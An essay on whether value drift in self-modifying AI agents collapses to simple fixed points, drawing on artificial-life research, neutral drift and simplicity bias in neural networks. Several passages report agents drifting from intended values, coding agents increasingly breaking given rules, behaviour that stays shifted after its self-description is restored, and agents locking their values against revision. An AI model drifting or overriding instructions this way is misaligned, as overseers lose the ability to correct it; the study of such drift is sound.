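# Do drifting values in self-modifying agents collapse into simple fixed points?

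## What it would mean for values to collapse

A self-modifying agent is a program that can change its own code, neural-network parameters, memory or goals, or those of its successor. It can also change what it values, sometimes without deciding to. Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems act on the values people intend, call this value drift. Researchers in artificial life, who build evolving systems in software, have worked for decades on a related problem, which is that most of their systems produce new forms for a while and then stop. This suggests that drifting values might also stop producing anything new and end up fixed and simple.

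### A small example

Suppose an agent that runs errands has four goals: speed, accuracy, low cost and privacy. It scores every possible plan on each goal, multiplies each score by that goal's weight, and picks the plan with the highest total. The weights start at 0.25 each and always sum to one. After each task the agent may rewrite them.

Suppose an agent has four goals, one of which is speed. After each task, it multiplies the weight of whichever goal its plan served best by 1.1, then rescales all the weights. If speed comes out ahead a few times, the agent starts to favour faster plans, and speed comes out ahead more often. Sixty wins in a row raise speed's share of the total weight from 25 to 99 per cent. Suppose instead that the agent has worked out target weights from experience, such as 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and moves a tenth of the way towards them after every task. After 44 tasks,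 less than a hundredth of the original gap remains. The weights almost stop changing under both rules, but only the multiplying rule reduces the four goals to effectively one.

An agent's *value system* is whatever in it ranks outcomes or actions and so steers what it does and learns. Here, that is the weights and the procedure that turns them into choices. *Value drift* is any change in that system that the earlier system did not choose. Each small rewrite in favour of speed may look sensible when it is made, but the original equal weights did not favour an agent that cares only about speed, so the outcome counts as drift. Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, regards this build-up of locally reasonable updates as the main way self-modifying agents go wrong, ahead of any sudden break.

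An agent can modify itself at different depths. Tallam divides a language-model agent into five layers: its original training, its later alignment training, a written self-description, stored memory, and parameters that keep changing while the agent works. An overseer can read and undo an edit to the self-description, but can detect a change in the parameters only through the agent's behaviour.

*Neutral drift* is change by chance alone, with no variant at an advantage, as would happen if the agent only added a small random number to each weight. *Selection* is change that occurs because some variants persist or leave more copies than others, as when the agent drafts ten lists of weights, tries them all on old tasks and keeps the best. The *evaluator* is whatever does the scoring: an environment, a benchmark, a judge model or the agent itself. In *Value Dynamics*, an experiment with small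 language models, a model writes six answers to each prompt, and a judge, acting as the evaluator, picks two for the next round of training. The trained model's preference for risky gambles moves towards whatever the judge kept.

### Fixed points and attractors

A *fixed point* is a state that the system's rule of change leaves unchanged. An *attractor* is a state, or a set of states, that a system moves towards from many starting points and then stays near. Neither implies the other. *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (Goertzel, 2024) builds on two theorems that show the difference.

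Brouwer's theorem guarantees a fixed point for every continuous map from a closed, bounded, convex region of ordinary space to itself. The possible lists of four weights form such a region, so every continuous rewriting rule has at least one fixed point, but the agent may never reach one. For example, a rule could move each goal's weight to the next goal in the list, and the last goal's weight to the first. Four equal weights are a fixed point of this rule, but an agent that starts with weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 returns to those weights every four tasks and never settles.

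Guaranteeing that an agent's values converge to a fixed point takes a stronger condition. Let F be the rule and d the distance between two states. If there is a constant c below one such that d(F(x), F(y)) ≤ c·d(x, y) for all x and y, the Contraction Mapping Principle guarantees exactly one fixed point, and applying the rule repeatedly converges to it from any starting state. The averaging rule in the example meets this condition with c = 0.9. The theorem doesn't limit how complicated the fixed point can be.

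The multiplying rule can trap the agent in a different way. If the agent rounds its weights, a goal whose weight falls to zero stays at zero, because multiplication can't raise it again. Having all the weight on speed is then an *absorbing state*, which the system never leaves once it enters.

### Two questions in one word

"Collapse" can suggest both that values stop changing and that what remains is simple. Here it means that a value system loses most of its content or variety and ends in a simple state. Values that only stop changing have not collapsed, and some designers would welcome that stability. *Alignment as a Dynamic Process*, for example, describes aligning an agent with changeable aims as guiding those aims to an equilibrium that produces acceptable behaviour.

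A recent experiment shows how easy it is to confuse the two questions. In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026) gave coding agents short value statements and let each agent improve a program over 15 sessions. One statement favoured bold changes ("openness") and another proven methods ("conservation"). On a programming-contest problem with the statements held fixed, average final scores ran from 511,544 under conservation to 571,927 under openness. When the agents could edit their own statements, the averages ran from 536,851 to 557,242, about a third of the earlier range.

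The scores converged, which looks like a move toward a common set of values. But in a preliminary reading, the edited statements had typically grown to several times their original length, and most had become highly specific to the task. It is unknown whether the edits were slowing down, and 15 sessions is a short run.

Length is a poor guide to complexity. The standard measure, algorithmic complexity, is the length of the shortest program that generates a description, and by that measure random strings are the most complex. In *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution*, Standish avoids this problem by counting how many other descriptions an interpreter would treat as equivalent. A description with more equivalents is less complex. By this measure, two statements of values are equivalent if they always lead to the same choices, so padding a statement doesn't make it more complex. Standish measured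 evolving programs that grew more than sixfold in length with no rise in complexity. The longer statements in the coding experiment could be richer value systems or just wordier ones, and nobody has yet tested which.

*The MODES Toolbox*, an artificial life paper by Dolson, Vostinar and colleagues, measures change, novelty, complexity and ecological diversity separately. It treats change as a precondition for novelty, and novelty as a precondition for indefinite growth in complexity. A system can fail at any of these steps, and one that stops changing may be simple or complex.

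### Three long-run outcomes

Given enough time, a value system can reach a fixed point, keep changing within bounds, or keep producing new values. Simple and complex versions of all three are easy to construct for the errand agent.

| Long-run outcome | Simple version | Complex version |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed point | All weight on speed | Many weighted goals, with exceptions and rules for conflicts, none of which change any more |
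| Wandering within bounds | Speed and accuracy swap places after every task | Dozens of goals whose weights shift with circumstances and never repeat, yet stay within a certain range |
| Continued novelty | A new goal for every task, each a copy of the last with the next number filled in | New kinds of goal that build on earlier ones, as new forms of life have done |

Goertzel uses the term "reflective strange attractors" for the complex kind of wandering, in which goals keep changing at a moderate pace. Goertzel models an agent as a probability distribution over its possible states, so the distribution can stay at a fixed point while the particular goals keep changing. Whether such a system has "settled" depends on whether one looks at the distribution or the goals. Goertzel only sketches the mathematics, and the proposal is a design for future systems, so it shows little more than that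 the category is coherent.

Continued novelty is called *open-endedness*, meaning the production of novel forms with no sign of levelling off, but definitions vary. *TerraLingua* (2026) adds that the outcomes should become increasingly complex. In *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution* (2019), Packard, Bedau and colleagues ask for "interesting" novelty. They admit that the word is vague but have a good reason to include it, because a very simple system by Hintze endlessly generates new entities that are all statistically much alike. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024) requires that the sequence be both novel and learnable to an observer. Its test case is a television showing random noise, which keeps changing without developing into anything.

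*A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics* (Bedau, Snyder and Packard, 1998) offers the nearest thing to a standard classification. It sorts evolving systems by whether adaptive novelty is absent, bounded or unbounded. These classes do not match the rows of the table exactly, because they track only adaptive change. For example, a population that mutates forever under neutral drift belongs to the same class as one that never changes.

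*Formal Definitions of Unbounded Evolution and Innovation Reveal Universal Mechanisms* (Adams, Zenil and colleagues, 2016) starts from the fact that a finite, closed, deterministic system must eventually repeat itself. If the errand agent stores its weights as whole percentages, there are 176,851 possible lists. If the current list alone determines the next one, the agent must return to an earlier list within that many tasks, and from then on it cycles or stands still. Outside input can postpone the repetition, and the paper concludes that lasting novelty is possible only for a system coupled to an environment. An agent that takes its tasks from the world has such a coupling, but one that learns only from its own output may not.

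### The argument from artificial life

In premises, the case for expecting stagnation runs as follows:

1. Most evolving systems soon stop producing novelty.
2. Value systems under self-modification are evolving systems.
3. So value systems left to drift will probably stop producing novelty too.

The evidence for the opening premise is the track record of artificial evolution. Standish writes that Tierra and Avida, two well-known worlds of evolving programs, begin with a rich diversity of organisms and "ultimately peter out". Dolson and colleagues report a consensus that nobody is close to building a fully open-ended system. Life on Earth is the great exception. One common explanation for the failures is that the programs exhaust a fairly simple environment. If that is right, the track record is weaker evidence about an agent that works among people, where the environment is far more complex.

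The claim that value systems evolve is weaker. Bedau and colleagues define an evolving system as a population of components that are born, live and die, with inherited traits. A single agent is not a population, and it is unclear what should count as its components. The answer depends heavily on this choice. If the components are the agent's goals, the errand agent has four and no way to add a fifth, so variety can only fall. If they are draft value lists, variety depends on how the agent writes its drafts and on what the evaluator keeps.

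Populations also have a protection that a lone agent lacks, because steadier agents can replace those that drift. Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal, in *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?*, simulated 10,000 agents with different chances of drifting out of alignment. Each step removed the drifted agents that a detector could catch and replaced them with aligned agents whose traits came from the current population. Fast drifters disappeared first, the average time to drift rose steadily, and the aligned share fell only with the logarithm of the number of steps. The size of the benefit depended on how many slow drifters there were at the start.

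Agents may also protect their values by examining a proposed change and refusing it, which organisms cannot do with their mutations. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) analyses this possibility. Such protection may be imperfect. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) concludes that values can drift even when the agent's error at every step stays below a fixed bound.

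The most serious gap is between stagnation and collapse. Even if the argument holds, it shows only that novelty ends. Collapse to a simple fixed point requires a further premise, missing from the record, that whatever remains is simple. In biology, stabilising selection removes departures from an existing form, so a complicated organ can stay the same for a very long time because every change makes it worse. Complicated values could stop changing for the same reason.

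### What counts as evidence about values

Experiments on this question observe an agent's explicit goals, its behaviour, or the course of a conversation. Only a change in explicit goals is direct evidence about values, and only if the agent uses those goals to rank its options. The errand agent does, since its weights enter the sum that picks the plan. It is less clear whether a language-model agent ranks its options by the values it writes down. In *MicroVerse*, Ng, Joshi and colleagues (2026) placed 25 agents in a simulated desert and let them revise a profile of their own values and moral boundaries. In a pilot study the agents added 111 boundaries, 27 of them against self-deception. The simulation enforced none of these, and Ng and colleagues warn that a model's self-description, behaviour and underlying preferences may differ.

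Tallam's small experiment shows that an agent's behaviour can stop matching the self-description that is supposed to govern it. An agent with a cautious self-description scored 2.0 on a scale of decisive, caveat-free behaviour. After Tallam gave it a bolder self-description and let it build up memories under that description, it scored 7.0. Tallam then restored the cautious text but left the memories in place, and the score fell only to 5.4, so about two-thirds of the shift remained. The exact figure means little, because the experiment used only five test tasks and another model as judge, but an observer who read only the self-description would have concluded that the agent was back to normal.

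Behaviour can also be a misleading sign of values, because it can change while they stay the same. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) measured how often coding agents broke the rules they were given, and found that violations tended to increase as a session went on. The agents readily dropped rules that conflicted with security or privacy, but resisted pressure to compromise security or privacy. The most likely explanation is that the agents' ranking of values stayed the same and gradually overrode their instructions.

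A conversation is even further removed from a collapse of values. Two language models left to talk may keep returning to one theme until they do little but repeat it. This looks very much like a fixed point, but only the text that each model reads before writing its next turn has settled. The models' parameters are unchanged, and a new conversation starts without that text.

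## What random change does when nothing selects

When a group of agents ends up with the same values, an evaluator may have favoured those values, or they may have spread by chance. Neutral drift, which is random change without selection, is the baseline for telling the two apart. Chance alone can make a population's values uniform or stop a single agent's values from changing, but the resulting values don't have to be simple.

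### Copying by chance

Suppose a population starts with 20 agents, each with a different value system. In every generation, 20 new agents replace the old ones, and each new agent copies the values of one old agent picked at random. Some value systems leave several copies and others leave none, so the number of different value systems falls.

One measure of diversity is the chance that two randomly picked agents have different values. In a population of N, two new agents copy the same old agent with probability 1/N, in which case their values match. Otherwise they are as likely to differ as any two old agents were. Diversity is therefore multiplied by (1 − 1/N) each generation. With N = 20, about 36 per cent of it is left after 20 generations and less than 1 per cent after 100. One value system takes over after roughly 40 generations on average. A population of 1,000 loses diversity fifty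 times more slowly, but eventually loses all of it too.

Each of the 20 original value systems has a 5 per cent chance of taking over the population, whether it contains one goal or a hundred. The population becomes uniform, but the value system that takes over keeps all its contents, so it is no simpler than it was at the start.

The result is different if the things being copied are goals inside one agent. Suppose an agent repeatedly rewrites a list of 20 goals, each time filling every line with a copy of a random line from the old list. The arithmetic is the same, and after roughly 40 rewrites every line contains the same goal. This agent's values have collapsed, although nothing favoured the surviving goal.

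New variants counteract the loss. Suppose each copy has a small chance m of carrying a value system that no agent has held before. Let F be the chance that two agents match. They match only if neither is new and they copied either the same agent or two agents that already matched. When losses and gains balance,

F = (1 − m)² × [1/N + (1 − 1/N) × F].

For small m this gives F ≈ 1/(1 + 2Nm). Its inverse, 1 + 2Nm, is the effective number of variants, which is the number of equally common variants that would give the same chance of a match. *Molecular Evolution Activities* recounts that the geneticist Motoo Kimura found the corresponding formula for genes and sent it to James Crow in a letter in July 1959. Kimura's formula has 4 in place of 2 because it describes organisms that carry two copies of each gene.

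The population produces Nm new variants per generation. When Nm is 1, it maintains about three effective variants, however large it is. With 20 agents and m at 1 per cent, the effective number is only 1.4, so a single value system usually dominates. But each new variant has a 1/N chance of eventually taking over, so one arbitrary value system replaces another at an average rate of N × m × 1/N = m, or once every 100 generations here.

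Uniformity lasts only if m is close to zero. That could happen among AI systems that copy themselves exactly, or in language models trained only on their own answers, where a rare answer that doesn't appear in one round may be missing from the next.

### An agent that can lock itself

A lone agent has no neighbours to copy, so its values drift through a chain of its own revisions, each starting from the values the previous one left. Some value systems forbid further revision. If a random revision produces one of these and the agent obeys it, the chain ends and the agent is in an absorbing state.

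Suppose an agent has a 0.1 per cent risk of locking at each revision. Its chance of getting through 1,000 revisions without locking is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or 37 per cent, so 63 per cent of such agents have locked by then. After 5,000 revisions, more than 99 per cent have. A smaller risk only delays locking, as long as the risk stays constant.

An agent has a chance of never locking if its risk of locking falls fast enough from one revision to the next. That chance is the product of its chances of surviving each revision, and it is above zero exactly when the risks have a finite sum and none of them equals 1. If the risks are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the chance of surviving k revisions is (k + 2)/(2k + 2), which falls towards one half, so half of these agents never lock. Risks of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on also shrink towards zero, but too slowly for their sum to be finite. The chance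 of surviving k revisions is then 1/(k + 1), which falls towards zero, so every agent eventually locks.

This condition is hard to meet in practice. An agent could check each revision for rules that block later revisions, but a check of fixed quality leaves the same risk each time, so the checks would have to keep improving indefinitely.

Data from a group of agents could make escape look more likely than it is. Suppose half the agents have a constant 1 per cent risk of locking at each revision and the other half have a 0.01 per cent risk. After 1,000 revisions, almost all of the first half have locked, while about 90 per cent of the second half remain unlocked. The average risk among unlocked agents has dropped from about 0.5 to 0.01 per cent, although no agent has become safer. The simulation by Clymer and colleagues sorted its agents in a similar way.

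A locked value system can be complex. The rule against revision may be one line at the end of a long list of goals and exceptions, all of which it preserves. The lock prevents only the agent's own revisions, so a developer may still be able to edit the values. Whether agents tend to lock in simple values depends on which values random revision tends to produce.

### Complex value systems outnumber simple ones

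One argument for expecting random revision to produce complex values is that they far outnumber simple ones. If we write each value system as a string of n binary digits, there are 2ⁿ possible strings but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs that are more than ten digits shorter. So fewer than one string in 1,000 can be compressed by more than ten digits, and nearly all strings are about as complex as their length allows.

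In *Beyond Typical Strings*, Erturk, Sharkey and colleagues (2026) estimated how many strings have each level of complexity, for lengths from 64 to 640 digits. The number grew roughly as 2ᴷ, where K is the complexity in binary digits. They needed a special sampling method to find the simple strings, because picking 64-digit strings at random would turn up one of the two simplest, all zeros or all ones, about once in nine billion billion tries.

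Suppose an agent's values are a string of 100 zeros, and each revision flips one randomly chosen digit. After 200 revisions, about 49 of the digits are ones, in no particular pattern. The string can return to all zeros, but on average it does so only about once every 10³⁰ revisions. With this encoding, drift makes a simple value system complex and then almost never makes it simple again.

McShea and Brandon (2010) reach a similar expectation on different grounds in *Biology's First Law*. Their "zero-force evolutionary law" says that wherever there is variation and heredity, diversity and complexity tend to increase, though selection or constraints can oppose the tendency. The reason is that diversity and complexity are both measures of variance, which tends to grow as random events accumulate. They compare this to a picket fence whose pickets start out alike and diverge as accidents happen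 to each one. The increase is only probable, because chance could also make the pickets more similar. *A quantitative formulation of biology's first law* uses random walks to calculate how probable the increase is and how large.

McShea, in *evolution of complexity*, defines complexity as differentiation among parts, not as the length of the shortest description. If the errand agent's four weights are its parts, they are least differentiated when equal and most differentiated when all the weight is on speed, which gives the largest variance possible for four weights that add up to one. The collapsed agent is therefore the most complex by this measure, so the law could be true and still offer no protection against collapse.

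The law is also disputed. Barrett, Clatterbuck and colleagues (2012), in *Puzzles for ZFEL, McShea and Brandon's zero force evolutionary law*, propose instead that diversity and complexity stay the same when no evolutionary causes act. Much of this disagreement seems to be about whether random mutation and drift count as causes. The dispute matters little for an agent whose values change at random, since both sides can accept that random changes have effects.

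Simulations give some support to the idea that complexity can rise without selection, but they also suggest a limit. *Evolutionary Simulations Reveal Role for Genomic Recombination* followed simulated gene networks for a million generations. In some populations fitter individuals left more offspring, while in others reproduction was random. Both kinds reached the same plateau of complexity, and the populations without selection got there sooner. A plateau is therefore poor evidence that an evaluator was holding complexity at that level.

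Neutral change can also make complexity hard to undo. *Mapping life's disparity and evolutionary constraints in a geometric complexity space* describes a theory called constructive neutral evolution, in which useless structures accumulate and working parts come to depend on them. Something similar could happen in a value system if a rule that does nothing lasted long enough for other rules to refer to it. The same paper finds no consensus on why life's maximum complexity has risen. That maximum could rise even if most organisms stayed simple.

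### Why random change can still favour simplicity

The counting argument assumes that random change is equally likely to produce every value system. This is true when changes act directly on the final string, but it can fail when they act on instructions for making it. *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution* (Johnston, Dingle and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with monkeys typing at random. If a keyboard has M keys, a monkey types a given 1,000-digit string with probability 1/M¹⁰⁰⁰. But if a computer runs whatever the monkey types, a 21-character program can print "01" 500 times. That string now appears with probability at least 1/M²¹, while a string with no pattern is barely more likely than before.

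Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, turned this intuition into a bound for ordinary systems that convert inputs into outputs. If P(x) is the probability that a random input produces output x, and K(x) is the approximate complexity of x, then

P(x) ≤ 2^(−aK(x) − b),

where a and b depend on the system but not on the output. With a = 1 and b = 0, an output with a complexity of 20 binary digits can appear at most about once in a million tries.

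The proof builds short descriptions for common outputs. Anyone who knows the map from inputs to outputs can run it on every input and count how often each output appears. They can then give common outputs short code words, as Morse code does with common letters. An output x that appears with probability P(x) gets a code word of about log₂(1/P(x)) binary digits. Common outputs therefore have short descriptions, so a complex output must be rare.

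The argument requires the map to be simple, because otherwise the description of x would have to include a long description of the map. The map must also be nonlinear, with many possible outputs and far more inputs than outputs. And it shouldn't produce many outputs like the digits of π, which are simple to generate but come out as complex when measured with a compression program.

Dingle and colleagues found the predicted bias towards simple outputs in models of RNA folding, plant growth, financial trading and the body's daily rhythm. They also built a model without this bias by multiplying a random input by a 32-by-32 table of randomly chosen 1s and −1s, then turning each result into a 0 or a 1. Some outputs were far more common than others, but the common ones were no simpler, because the table was complex. When they filled similar tables by repeating one simple row, shifted along by one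 place each time, the bias towards simple outputs returned.

Dingle and colleagues warn that even where the bias makes a simple output much more likely than any particular complex one, simple outputs may be uncommon as a group because there are so many more complex ones. Suppose the number of outputs with complexity K grows as 2ᴷ while the probability of each falls as 2^(−aK). Their combined probability then changes as 2^((1 − a)K). If a is one, the two effects cancel and every level of complexity is equally likely. If a is one half, a particular output of complexity 40 is about a thousand times less likely than one of complexity 20. But there are about a million times as many outputs of complexity 40, so as a group they are about a thousand times more likely.

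### What evolution produces when shapes are equally fit

Evidence from biology suggests the bias can be strong enough to matter. Johnston and colleagues simulated the evolution of shapes made of square tiles, a simplified model of how proteins assemble into larger complexes. Each genome was a binary string that listed the tiles and determined which edges stuck together. Selection favoured all shapes made of exactly 16 tiles equally. There are 13,079,255 such shapes, and the 17 most symmetrical made up about 30 per cent of those that took over the population.

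Symmetrical shapes can reuse the same kind of tile, so they need fewer digits of the genome to be set a particular way, and more genomes produce them. When Johnston and colleagues drew 100 million genomes at random, the frequencies of the 16-tile shapes closely matched those from the evolutionary runs.

This is compatible with the earlier result that an arbitrary variant takes over. When copying is random, a variant's content doesn't affect its chance of being copied. But a variant has to appear before it can take over, and simple variants may appear much more often than complex ones.

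Real molecules show a similar pattern. RNA strands 30 units long could fold into about three million structures, but a database of natural RNA contained only 17,603 of them, mostly simple ones. Each structure's frequency in the database correlated at 0.71 with its frequency among random sequences. Selection has acted on natural RNA, so this doesn't test neutral drift alone, but random sequences would predict the database frequencies poorly if selection had determined most of the pattern.

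Johnston and colleagues expect the bias toward simplicity to be weak for traits that many genes affect. An agent's values may be more like those traits than like the shape of a molecule. If an agent's caution depends slightly on each of a million parameters, random changes may raise or lower it about equally often.

### How the encoding decides

Whether drift favours simple values depends on how the agent's values are stored and read. If the errand agent's four weights go straight into the sum that ranks its plans, each list of weights is a different value system, so there is no reason to expect a bias towards simplicity and the counting argument applies. If the agent instead stores a short program that generates its goals, many programs may generate the same goals, and simple sets of goals could be much more common than complex ones.

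A written statement of values is a harder case. Many wordings lead to the same choices, so there are plenty of surplus inputs. But the map from words to choices is a language model with billions of parameters, which is far from simple. Random edits to the statement might still produce some values more often than others, but as with the random table, those values might be no simpler than the rest.

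Agents usually revise existing values rather than draw new ones from scratch. *Bounding phenotype transition probabilities via conditional complexity* (Dingle, Hagolani and colleagues, 2025) studies single random changes to an existing input. It bounds the probability of a new output using the extra information needed to produce it from the old one, instead of the new output's full complexity. A single change can therefore often produce an output that is simple or similar to the current one, but only rarely one that is both complex and very different. The pattern appeared in models of daily rhythms, gene networks, seal teeth and self-assembling tiles, but was doubtful in a model of protein folding. Few of the models met all three levels of accuracy tested.

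An agent with complex values can jump to simple ones, but the bound does not imply that it will stay there. Suppose every change to the encoding is as likely as its reverse, and some series of changes connects any two encodings. Then in the long run the agent spends equal time in every encoding, so its time with any value system is proportional to the number of encodings that produce it. It often visits values that many encodings produce, but it keeps leaving them. It would stay for good only if there were an absorbing state or some other force keeping it there.

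### Neural networks

As far as anyone can tell, many AI agents store their values in the weights of a neural network, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. The network's design defines the map from weights to behaviour, and that design can be quite simple.

The most informative test is by Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*. They gave small networks random weights and recorded which function each one computed. Each function assigns a yes or no to each of the 128 possible combinations of seven binary digits, so there are 2¹²⁸ functions. When the weights had a narrow spread, the bias towards simple functions almost exactly offset the greater number of complex ones, so the networks were about equally likely to compute a function at any level of complexity. When the spread was eight times as wide, the simplest functions were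 still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function, but most networks computed complex functions because there were so many more of them.

Mingard and colleagues also trained the networks on half of the 128 combinations. Networks with the narrow spread typically learned functions simpler than the target function, while those with the wide spread typically learned more complex ones.

Drift could move a network from one setting to the other. If every revision adds independent noise with a tenth of the weights' original spread, the spread reaches eight times its original size after 6,300 revisions. A network that began with no overall bias toward simple or complex functions would then mostly compute complex ones. This is a calculation about random weights, and nobody has tested it on an agent's values. The result also depends on the network's activation function, the rule each unit uses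 to turn its input into an output. Mingard and colleagues found that the spread barely affected the bias in networks with a common activation function called ReLU.

Designers can change the bias on purpose. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trace it to the ReLU activation function and search for alternatives that favour more complex solutions. These performed better on several tasks, though the best ones for image tasks were nearly identical to the standard choices. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) reviews evidence of a similar bias in transformers, the networks behind current language models. They have difficulty learning functions whose output changes when a small part of the input does. A value system full of exceptions might be such a function, since one detail can reverse the right choice.

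It's less clear how far results about random weights carry over to trained networks. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) compared ordinary training with picking weights at random among those that fit the training examples perfectly, using small image classifiers and 30, 300 or 600 examples. The trained networks did better on new images, but their advantage generally shrank as the number of examples grew. Random sampling may therefore be a better guide to trained networks with more training data, though these networks were tiny by current standards.

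A preference for simple functions also doesn't guarantee the right ones. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that recent theories attribute neural networks' success to their preference for simple models, but lack a proof that simpler models generalise better. A network could learn a simple rule that fits every example of the values its designers intended but is still wrong.

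More data can overcome the preference for simple rules. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest combined description of a rule and the data. A complicated rule takes longer to describe, but it can still reduce the total length if it shortens the description of enough data. They predicted that networks would start with simple shortcuts and move to complex features as data increased, and networks trained on a partly artificial benchmark did so. If values behave the same way, an agent that keeps learning from many varied human choices could have good reason to keep complicated values, while one with little evidence to account for would be more likely to settle for a simple rule.

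## Tierra and Avida: why evolving programs stop producing novelty

Under neutral drift, the complexity of a value system depends on its encoding and on luck. Under selection, it also depends on what the evaluator rewards. A 1960s experiment with a virus shows how strong that influence can be.

### A virus that lost most of its genes

Qβ is a virus that infects bacteria and stores its genes in a strand of RNA. Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman (1967), in *An Extracellular Darwinian Experiment with a Self-Duplicating Nucleic Acid Molecule*, put this RNA in a test tube with building blocks and the enzyme that copies it. After 20 minutes they moved a small sample to a fresh tube, and repeated this 74 times. Over the series they cut the copying time to five minutes, which favoured strands that were copied quickly.

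In nature, the RNA has to carry genes for the virus's protein coat and for part of the copying enzyme. In the tube it needed neither, because the experimenters supplied the enzyme and the virus had nothing to infect. Shorter strands take less time to copy, so strands that lost these genes had an advantage. After the fourth transfer, the tubes no longer produced infectious RNA. By the 74th, the RNA had lost 83 per cent of its length. The enzyme also built it 2.6 times as fast, and since each copy needed 17 per cent as much material, the number of strands grew about 15 times as fast.

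The RNA couldn't lose everything, because the enzyme has to recognise a strand before copying it, and it didn't copy random fragments of the viral RNA. The strand was still shrinking late in the experiment, so it may not have reached its minimum length.

### How Tierra works

Thomas Ray, an ecologist, wanted to watch computer programs evolve without deciding in advance what would count as success. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes the result, a simulated computer called Tierra. Its memory holds 60,000 instructions, of 32 kinds. Each program occupies a block of memory that other programs can read and run but can't overwrite.

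The programs take turns using the processor for short periods. When memory is about 80 per cent full, Tierra starts deleting programs, usually the oldest, though it removes error-making programs sooner. Tierra also introduces mutations by changing about one binary digit in memory for every 10,000 instructions the programs run, and by making about one copying error for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions they copy.

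Ray wrote the first program by hand. It is 80 instructions long and only copies itself. It finds its own beginning and end, subtracts to get its length, reserves a block of that size, copies itself there one instruction at a time, and releases the copy as an independent program. It locates parts of its code by searching for the nearest matching short pattern of marker instructions. Once about 375 copies fill the memory, programs compete for space and processor time. The evaluator is this environment, including the other programs in it.

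### Parasites and resistance

One small mutation changes the marker for the copying routine into the marker for the end of the program. A program with this mutation measures its length as 45 instructions, so its offspring lacks the copying routine. The offspring can't reproduce alone, but when it searches for the missing routine, it can find the one in a neighbour's code, which it is allowed to run. This makes it a parasite, and parasites usually appeared within the first few million instructions of a run.

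When parasites became too common, many had no host within reach and died out, which let the hosts recover. Some programs of 79 instructions evolved resistance, and a 51-instruction parasite got around it. Hyper-parasites took over the processor time of any parasite that ran their code, and drove parasites to extinction. Later, 61-instruction programs evolved that could reproduce only next to similar programs. They were followed by 27-instruction "cheaters" that sat between them and intercepted control of execution.

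Ray planned none of this. He wrote that the creatures "invent their own fitness functions", because a program's success came to depend on which other programs were around. What made a program successful therefore changed as the population did. Ray also quoted the theorist Cariani's warning that such systems would not be useful for human purposes, since their criteria might diverge from ours.

### Why cheap copying favours short programs

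Suppose a program of length L needs c processor steps to copy each instruction. One copy costs cL steps, so if all programs get equal time, the rate of reproduction is proportional to 1/(cL). A program half as long reproduces twice as fast. Tierra also lets the experimenter make each program's time slice proportional to Lᵖ. The rate of reproduction is then proportional to

Lᵖ/(cL) = Lᵖ⁻¹/c.

Short programs have the advantage when p is below one, long programs have it when p is above one, and length makes no difference when p equals one. A lower c helps at every value of p, which is why *Complex Structures* describes the pressure for more efficient copying as constant.

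*Evolutionary Optimization* (Ray, 1995) reports that the shortest self-copying program to evolve in runs that favoured short programs had 22 instructions. It reproduced in 146 steps, against 839 for the original program. Its shorter length made it about 3.6 times faster, and using fewer steps to copy each instruction made it another 1.6 times faster. Other runs with the same settings but different random numbers stopped shrinking at 27 or 30 instructions, even when they ran for much longer. Selection for short programs therefore had several possible end points, and which one a run reached depended on chance.

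The instruction set also affected how much the programs shrank. Ray (1995) found that they shrank to 34 per cent of their original length on average with one set, but only to 48 per cent with another. With the first set, runs took between about 350 and 2,000 generations to level off.

When Ray favoured long programs instead, they usually grew to several hundred instructions before levelling off, though in one run they passed 23,000. When length made no difference, programs stayed near their original size for between 178 million and 1.44 billion executed instructions. Programs of about 400 to 800 instructions then took over within another one or two million executed instructions. Two populations later died out as their programs grew longer still. At Tierra's usual error rates, a program of 1,000 instructions averages between 0.4 and one copying error per reproduction, and Ray thought programs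 this long probably had difficulty copying themselves exactly.

A program that copies itself in fewer steps doesn't always have simpler code. *an intricate adaptation* describes a program found at the end of a run of 15 billion instructions. The original program checked whether it had finished after each instruction it copied, but this one copied three instructions between checks. Its copying loop was more elaborate, yet it used six steps per copied instruction instead of ten. It had also evolved a way to double its share of processor time.

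### Measuring whether novelty has stopped

Mark Bedau and Norman Packard developed *evolutionary activity statistics* to test whether a system is still producing novelty, which a few striking adaptations can't show. Each component, such as a genotype (an exact genetic sequence) or a family of fossil species, has a counter that goes up by one for every time step the component exists. Persistence counts as evidence of usefulness because useless innovations tend to disappear.

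Some useless components persist by luck, however. To allow for this, Bedau and colleagues paired each run of an artificial world with a "shadow" run that had the same mutation rate. Whenever an agent was born in the real run, a random member of the shadow population reproduced, and whenever an agent died, a random shadow member died. The shadow run therefore had the same births and deaths but only neutral drift. If the average count is 500 in the real run and 400 in its shadow, only the difference of 100 is evidence of adaptation.

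The classification uses three quantities. Diversity is the number of components that exist at a given time, and mean activity is their average count. New activity measures how many components have just reached the count at which selection is a more likely explanation than luck.

| Class | Diversity | New activity | Mean activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: no adaptive novelty | Bounded | Zero | Zero |
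| 2: bounded | Bounded | Positive | Bounded |
| 3: unbounded | Unbounded | Positive | Bounded |

Here, a quantity counts as "unbounded" only if the highest value it has reached so far, divided by the time elapsed, does not shrink towards zero. Diversity that grew with the square root of time would therefore count as bounded, even though it would eventually pass any limit.

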